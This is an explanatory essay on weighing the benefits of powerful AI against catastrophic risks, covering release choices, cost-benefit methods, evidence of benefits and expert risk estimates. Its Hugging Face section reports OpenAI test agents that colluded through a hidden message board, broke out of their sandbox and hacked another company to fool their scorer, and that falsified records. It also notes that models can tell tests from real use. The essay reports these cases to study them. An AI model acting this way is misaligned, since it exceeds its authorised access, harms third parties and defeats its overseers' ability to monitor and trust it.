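# How to weigh the benefits of powerful AI against its catastrophic risks, and which mitigations to put first

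## What is being weighed, and what choices are there?

Powerful artificial intelligence could speed up medicine, science and economic growth, but it could also help cause disasters on the scale of a pandemic or worse. Economists, philosophers, AI companies and governments are now all working on how much of that danger to accept for the sake of the benefits. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, have acknowledged the danger, and their companies have continued to build stronger models. In May 2023 they joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

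Developers release new models faster than evidence about their risks accumulates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. When caution means holding back a useful model, patients and researchers go without it in the meantime.

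### One model with two uses

Anthropic had to make such a decision in 2026. Its new "Mythos-class" models were unusually good at biology and at finding software flaws, and in April it gave the first of them only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. By June it had a successor ready. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used this model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of 14 protein targets had yielded strong candidates. It also tested how well the model could predict the effect of a genetic change on the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as carriers. The model beat specialised protein models, although nobody had trained it for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The model also wrote an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows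 in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic offered the model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model, went to the public with automatic filters that pass risky questions to a weaker model. At launch, the filters caught almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for finer filters would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months, while an unfiltered model could have given a weapon-maker help available nowhere else. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filters, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so drug researchers still could not do professional work with the public version.

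Both the benefits and the harms in this decision are forecasts. The benefits are uncertain because a strong candidate molecule is still far from being a medicine. As of April 2026, no fully AI-designed drug had passed phase 3 trials, the last large tests before approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) estimates that the usual path from drug target to US approval takes 10 to 15 years, and a tenfold gain in one early stage shortens that path by far less than tenfold. The harms are uncertain because Anthropic's tests measure what the model could do for an attacker, not whether attackers would succeed. Most of the figures on both sides come from the company that sells the model.

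Anthropic was still using the two-version arrangement in December 2026, for the more capable Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, where the previous version scored 17.9%. The leading developers are close together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes within five points of Fable 5.2 on one coding test. Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, lags behind these capabilities. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet know how to align AI far more capable than people.

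### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that involves very many deaths or comparable damage to society. Studies set different thresholds for this harm, and a probability means little unless the threshold is stated. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. Covid-19, which killed more than 7 million people, would qualify. Existential risk is a narrower category, covering the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also counts the lasting disempowerment of humanity and a collapse too severe to recover from. By this definition, a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives it, while a pandemic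 that kills a hundred million people may not be one.

Misuse means using AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, for instance by making a pathogen or attacking a power grid. In a loss of control, AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI between May and July 2026, when agents it was testing in an isolated software environment found ways to coordinate, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents had done it.

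Competition and concentrated power can lead to catastrophe even when no user is malicious and the AI follows instructions. Companies and countries may skip tests, or hand more and more decisions to AI, because their rivals do. One group may also use AI to gain power that nobody else can check. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), racing makes every other kind of accident or abuse more likely because it creates pressure to deploy before adequate testing.

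Fixing one of these dangers can leave the others in place. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that perfectly aligned systems would not seize power for themselves, but would serve an aggressor as faithfully as they would serve anyone else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) If developers learned that a takeover by misaligned AI was unrealistic, catastrophic misuse could even become more likely.

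### From open release to a ban

Between releasing everything and never building it, a developer or a government has several choices.

| Choice | Who can use the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Anyone, on their own machines | Nobody can recall the copies or enforce safeguards on them |
| Public release with safeguards | Anyone, except on blocked topics | Filters also stop legitimate work |
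| Limited access | Vetted organisations | Everyone else goes without |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The public gains little directly, and outsiders see little |
| Slower development | Users of each model, at later dates | Later benefits from each new generation |
| Pause | Users of existing models | No new benefits until the pause ends |
| Ban | Nobody, for models above the limit | Whatever only those models could have done |

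How much a restriction improves safety depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible. If a rival offers the same ability to anyone, withholding a model protects few people and still deprives its users. Withholding can also reduce safety. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* is a plan for using AI to detect biological threats sooner and develop countermeasures faster, but defenders can't use a withheld model for either. Limited access is an attempt to give defenders the model first. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, only to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and confine the model to approved users in secure systems.

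Governments also make some of these choices. On June 12, 2026, three days after the public launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for foreign nationals, including those it employed. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the order about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for future models. Others want limits on development itself. An open letter in March 2023 called for a halt to training more advanced models until governments could regulate it. Another in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public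 support for doing so.

These measures act at different stages, and the danger begins before release. Training creates the dangerous ability and a file of trained parameters that a thief could copy. It may also give the model goals that nobody intended. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that were still being tested.

Internal use keeps the model away from most criminals, but staff may give it wide access to the company's own systems and use it to develop its successors. This use of AI to build more capable AI is called recursive self-improvement, and few people outside the company would see it happening. Public release adds a very large number of users, including some who are hostile and many who can find and report flaws. Tests before release do not settle which of these dangers is real. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a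 dangerous ability can stay hidden until the model is in service.

A limit on release therefore mainly reduces misuse and does much less to prevent loss of control during training and internal use. A pause in training addresses loss of control at those stages for future models, but it gives up whatever good those models would have done and leaves existing models as dangerous as they were.

### Tools for comparing gains and losses

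The usual starting point is expected value, the sum of the sizes of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive is 80 million expected deaths. What matters for a decision is how much it changes the expected value. If releasing a model raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 1.01%, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, and a defender of the release would have to show benefits of similar size. But nobody can measure the difference between a 1% and a 1.01% chance of extinction. Expected value also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same expected size, which many people reject.

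US agencies use the value of a statistical life to weigh lives against money. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million, which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not a price for the certain death of a particular person. Agencies use different figures, and the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025.

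*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). But the payment protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more, so Jones spreads it over time. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income each year could be justified. The 1% figure is deliberately lower than the median answers of 5% or 10% in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

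This method may not work for every size of risk. EPA regulations typically lower a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk spread evenly over 20 years is within that range, at about 1 in 2,000 a year, but the same risk in a single year is well outside it. At a 10% risk, the multiplication gives $1 million a person, nearly 12 years of US output per person, which most people could not pay. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, discusses a related objection from the legal scholar Richard Posner that willingness to pay is not proportional to risk, and that people may ask nothing for bearing a minuscule one. The article replies that a life is worth the same however small the threat to it. That is a moral claim, and relying on it gives up the method's main attraction, which is that it is based on what people themselves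 choose.

The sums also depend on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist or will exist anyway. An impersonal view also counts the good lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Figures from *The Black Hole Case* illustrate the difference. It values 6 billion lives at $5 million each, which puts the cost of extinction at $30 quadrillion. It then values each year of life at $129,000 and counts every year the Earth has left. At that rate, the first 39 years or so, roughly the remaining lifetimes of people now alive, add up to the same $30 quadrillion. Each later year adds about $770 trillion, unless one discounts the future. Jones's $100,000 figure doesn't depend on valuing future lives, since it counts only people already living.

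Even if avoiding a risk is worth a lot, that does not show it should come first. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) noted that charities recommended by GiveWell, which rates charities by their results, save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of $10 million. This is a fair warning, but $10 million is the most a life-saving measure may cost, and a good measure may cost much less. Cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, those charities would need $4 billion to save as many, so a programme that achieved the cut for $1 billion would do better even if we gave no weight to future generations.

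Grant-makers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much harm a solution would prevent, neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets, and tractability is how much the risk falls for a given increase in effort or money. Suppose one field spends $100 million a year and another spends $10 billion. An extra $10 million expands the first by 10% and the second by 0.1%. If the two problems are equally important and respond equally to a given percentage increase, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field. But the smaller field may well respond less, since a field is sometimes small because nobody knows what to do with more money.

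The test usually measures cost in money. It needs correcting for AI because much of the burden of a safeguard or a delay falls on people who never pay for it directly, such as the biologists whose questions Fable 5 diverted.

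## How large are the benefits, and what would delay cost?

Delaying AI postpones its benefits, so the harm from a delay depends on how large those benefits are and how soon they would arrive. Researchers have measured some benefits of AI systems already in use. Far larger benefits, such as cures for most diseases or a many-fold rise in economic growth, are still forecasts.

### Benefits already measured

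Hurricane forecasts are easy to check because the storm's actual path and strength are known within days. Google DeepMind's forecasting model learned from global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. Its review of that season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller advantage, with DeepMind's model slightly beating the official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours ahead. The gap widened in 2026, when the model's track forecasts up to September 6 beat the center's by as much as 30% at five days, though it only matched them on storm strength, according to Local 10's *The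 AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The model's predictions also change more from one run to the next, which makes it harder for officials to decide on an evacuation. All these figures measure accuracy, and how many lives an extra day of warning saves depends on whether people hear it and can leave.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, compared its crashes over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, with police records for human drivers in the same cities. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for people, a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Waymo left freeways out of the human figure and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. That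 last correction favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction still about 74%.

The company made this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did a separate one using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

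Studies of AI at work agree less well. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 programmers in all. Access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, but with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks on software they knew well. AI tools slowed them down, by 20% according to METR (2026), the evaluation group behind the trial. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but judged the data unreliable because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refused probably gain the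 most from AI, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit.

Faster work is not always better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which an AI assistant made customer-service agents faster and raised their ratings, but customers came back with unsolved problems as often as before. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, in which novices often gained most. In one of them, consultants using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than those working without it.

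In medicine, AI has mainly sped up the work that comes before human trials. Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, estimate that it takes 30–70% off the time needed to find a target in the body and a molecule that acts on it. Phase 1 trials then test safety and dose on a few dozen people, and phase 2 trials test whether the drug seems to work, on up to several hundred patients. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the best-known success rates for AI-discovered drugs: 21 of 24 passed phase 1, but only 4 of 10 passed phase 2. The phase 1 rate is well above the industry's usual rate, while the phase 2 rate is typical. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests this is because AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules, which helps in phase 1. Success in phase 2 depends on whether acting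 on the chosen target helps patients, and AI has not yet made that easier to predict.

*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports similar results from a newer sample. At small drug companies, 75% of AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, a much higher share than among comparable programmes without AI, and the two groups did equally well in phase 2.

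Raising the phase 1 pass rate would have a limited effect on drug approvals because most drugs already pass that phase. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1 and 33% pass phase 2, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. If nothing else changed, raising the phase 1 rate to 87.5% (21 of 24) would increase approvals by a quarter, while doubling the phase 2 rate would double them.

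Individual drugs have had mixed results. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with generative AI for a disease that scars the lungs, did better. BiopharmaTrend reported that in a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98.4 mL of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3 mL. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for a rival drug. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people in the industry dispute whether that makes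 it an AI-discovered drug.

### Can AI cure most diseases in ten years?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects far more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years (by 2031 to 2036). This is partly personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The length of clinical trials makes the forecast hard to believe. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical stage, and only about 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. A drug that starts trials at the end of 2026 and takes the median time would reach patients in 2035. Faster discovery would shorten the timeline only a little. If the whole path takes 12.5 years, the middle of the usual 10 to 15, about four of those years come before the trials, and even cutting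 them by 70% would save only about three years.

Amodei answered this objection in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can be shown to work quickly, as the Covid-19 vaccines were. This is a good argument for some diseases, because a large effect can be detected with fewer patients and some of the delay has nothing to do with biology. Roland blames slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials for much of the recent delay, and the FDA's review of zasocitinib should take only about six months. But no trial can show within weeks that a drug prevents dementia or keeps a cancer from returning for five years. Curing most major diseases by 2036 would require both much better drugs and much faster trials. Total development times instead grew in 2025, matching the longest of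 the past decade.

### Modest or explosive growth?

Amodei also expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly, and forecasts of growth differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He assumed that within a decade companies would find AI worth using for about 4.6% of the economy's work, and that it would make this work about 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%. His estimate of the savings comes from experiments with professional writers and call-centre agents.

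Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) considers growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, which would double the world economy in under three years. Today a country can reinvest its income in more machines, but it can't buy more people, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If AI could do all the work, a country could buy AI workers as well as machines, and some of those workers would invent better AI.

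The two forecasts differ because one assumes AI takes over nearly all work, including research, and the other assumes it takes over only part. Increasing the amount of affected work tenfold in Acemoglu's calculation doesn't close the gap, since it gives a gain of only 6.6% over ten years, or about 0.6% a year. Explosive growth needs the feedback loop, and any work that still requires people can interrupt it. For example, if an economy needs every task in fixed proportions and AI does 90% of the tasks for free, moving all the workers to the remaining 10% can raise output tenfold, but output then stops growing until someone automates the rest.

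Acemoglu's 4.6% already looks too low for desk work. Anthropic's latest model more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. Amodei also reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. This is the beginning of the feedback loop, but only in one industry, and the pace elsewhere is slower. In the places where Waymo operated during the period IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles, roughly 4,400 times Waymo's 50 million. Over the next ten years, growth well above Acemoglu's figure but well below 30% seems more likely than either, unless robots and automated laboratories improve as quickly as software has.

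### Frontier progress and wider use

Waymo could prevent many more injuries without better AI, but it needs more cars, more cities and permission from regulators. The hurricane model is even easier to spread, because Google DeepMind has published its trained parameters and it makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Weather services everywhere could adopt it even if all frontier development stopped. Call centres could also give new agents an assistant that already exists. Economists call this spread of existing technology diffusion.

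Some benefits require models more capable than today's best. If a stronger model could predict which biological targets matter in a disease, far fewer drugs would fail in phase 2 trials. Explosive economic growth also requires stronger models, because it depends on AI doing nearly all of the economy's work, which today's models can't do.

Slowing frontier development holds back only the benefits that depend on stronger models, and those would still come later if development resumes. Despite his high hopes for medicine, Amodei now wants companies to slow down. They would keep training models but take more time to make each one safe. Adoption of AI would still slow a little, because a new model often does the same task more cheaply or with fewer mistakes, and so wins over users for whom the old one was not good enough. The effect on benefits also depends heavily on how governments write the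 rules. A limit on the most capable general-purpose models would not affect a specialised weather model, but a broad ban on large-scale computing might.

### What a one-year delay would cost in lives

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses the daily figure to argue that going without superintelligence is dangerous too. If AI would cut annual deaths by 10%, a one-year delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. The other 56 million people would die that year with or without the delay.

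When those deaths occur depends on when the cut would have begun. The table counts the extra deaths that a one-year delay would cause within the next ten years.

| Cut in annual deaths | Full cut would start now | Cut would build up evenly over 20 years | Full cut would start in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 310,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 3.1 million | 0 |
| 50% | 31 million | 15.5 million | 0 |

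In the middle case, a 10% cut in deaths builds up over 20 years, growing by half a percentage point each year. A one-year delay therefore keeps the cut half a point smaller during each year of the build-up, which means 310,000 more deaths a year. Over all future years, the total is the same in all three columns, because each path loses one year of the full cut. But a benefit further in the future is less certain, and ordinary medicine may provide part of it in the meantime.

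Delaying frontier AI by a year may also delay its benefits by less than a year. Suppose a stronger model could find a new drug in 2028, but hospitals could not begin testing it until 2030. Finding the drug in 2029 would then cause no extra deaths. If trials could start as soon as the drug was found, it would reach patients a full year later, and the extra deaths would come around 2036.

The three percentages also differ in how much AI would have to achieve. Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years, or about 14,000 a year, so even forecasts that prevented all these deaths would cut annual deaths from all causes by only 0.02%. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. Driverless cars that halved this toll worldwide would cut all deaths by about 1%, but most of that gain would come from spreading the technology,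 and slower progress at the frontier would not forfeit it. A 10% cut would require major advances against heart disease or cancer, and a 50% cut would require something close to what Amodei forecasts.

With 8 billion people alive, 6.2 million deaths equal the expected deaths from about 0.08 percentage points of extinction risk. A delay that led to 6.2 million deaths would therefore save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.92%. For the 50% cut, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, and for the 1% cut by less than 0.01. Counting lives rather than years of life favours speed, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old and have few years left, whereas extinction would also kill the young. The reverse is true in Bostrom's timing model, because he assumes that superintelligence could make the old young again, so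 each death it prevented would add centuries of life.

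## How likely are AI catastrophes, and which are the most serious?

Delaying powerful AI would postpone its benefits. Whether a delay could lower the risk of extinction enough to justify that depends partly on how high the risk is to begin with. Researchers can't calculate this risk from past cases because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so they have asked experts and forecasters for estimates, investigated smaller failures, and tested whether AI helps people do dangerous things.

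### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three.

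The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals, over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that can't be measured in money, such as a global collapse of democracy.

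They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
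| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The exact order means little because both the intervals and the categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm on purpose. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the AI's own aims. An AI that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would fit both. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, is mostly a cause of the other harms. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, the most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%).

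Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. These percentages can't be added because one disaster could count under several risks, and the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. They also did not judge particular measures, so the drop between the scenarios reflects whatever policies each expert had in mind.

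The experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all of these risks. They held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing them.

### Why the Delphi figures may be too high

A catastrophe in this study can be far smaller than the word suggests. The death threshold is one million, and extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people. The financial threshold is $100 billion, which is one hundredth of the value of a million lives if each is worth $10 million.

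Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. Losses might reach even the higher threshold without a single great disaster. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI accounts for only part of them. An expert who added up ordinary fraud over five years could therefore have counted it as a catastrophe.

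The answer format probably pushed the figures up too. People who divide points among categories tend to give every category something, and an even split over five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, close to what the experts gave the worst risks. The experts gave even toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place, which looks more like an effect of the format than a considered forecast.

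The choice of experts can also change the results a great deal. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The other participants volunteered or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are more likely to answer such an invitation, and each participant rated only the risks in their own field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at about 50%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

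### Surveys and forecasts of extinction

The 5% median comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the best-known source of such figures. The mean was 16.2%, about three times higher, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on how the question was asked, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

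The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause more than 10% of humanity to die within a five-year period. The median estimate was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. For extinction alone, the experts' estimate was roughly 3%.

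Forecasters who do well on other subjects may not do as well on AI. *The 9.7 Percent*, from You On AI Field Guide, reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of only 9.7% to levels of AI ability that models reached by 2025. The experts did better but were still low, at 24.6%. People who underestimate how fast AI improves will probably also underestimate the dangers that depend on its abilities, although these results don't test either group's forecasts of catastrophe.

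The newest large set of forecasts comes from May and June 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, under two assumptions about AI progress. If progress is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe means at least 80 million expected deaths, about the same number as a 1% chance of extinction.

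The fast scenario has become more plausible since the panel began. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. Robots have not advanced as quickly, so the fast scenario may not fully arrive by 2030.

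The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their death threshold was 20,000 times higher. Their definition also included damage to rights and democracy, which may explain some of the gap, but the comparison is another reason to think their figures are too high.

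The two groups also differ on where the harm would come from. The panel most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The groups agree more closely on concentrated power. The panel's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040.

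Individual estimates of the worst outcomes vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from below 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives more recent estimates. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Amodei's often-quoted 10–25% refers to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", which people might survive. Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they cover different outcomes, time periods and conditions.

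### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, using 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

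The agents already had a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they got the answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The damage was limited. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its customers' data was not affected.

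OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that six days later OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

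For alignment, the agents' reasons matter more than the damage. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified parts of those records, though only in small tests and to deceive the scorer, not people. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also found that training had reinforced the cheating, so the company had accidentally taught the model some of this behaviour.

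This was still a long way from an AI takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. METR did not examine whether they would have caused more serious harm under other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with METR. There was so much material that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it.

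METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

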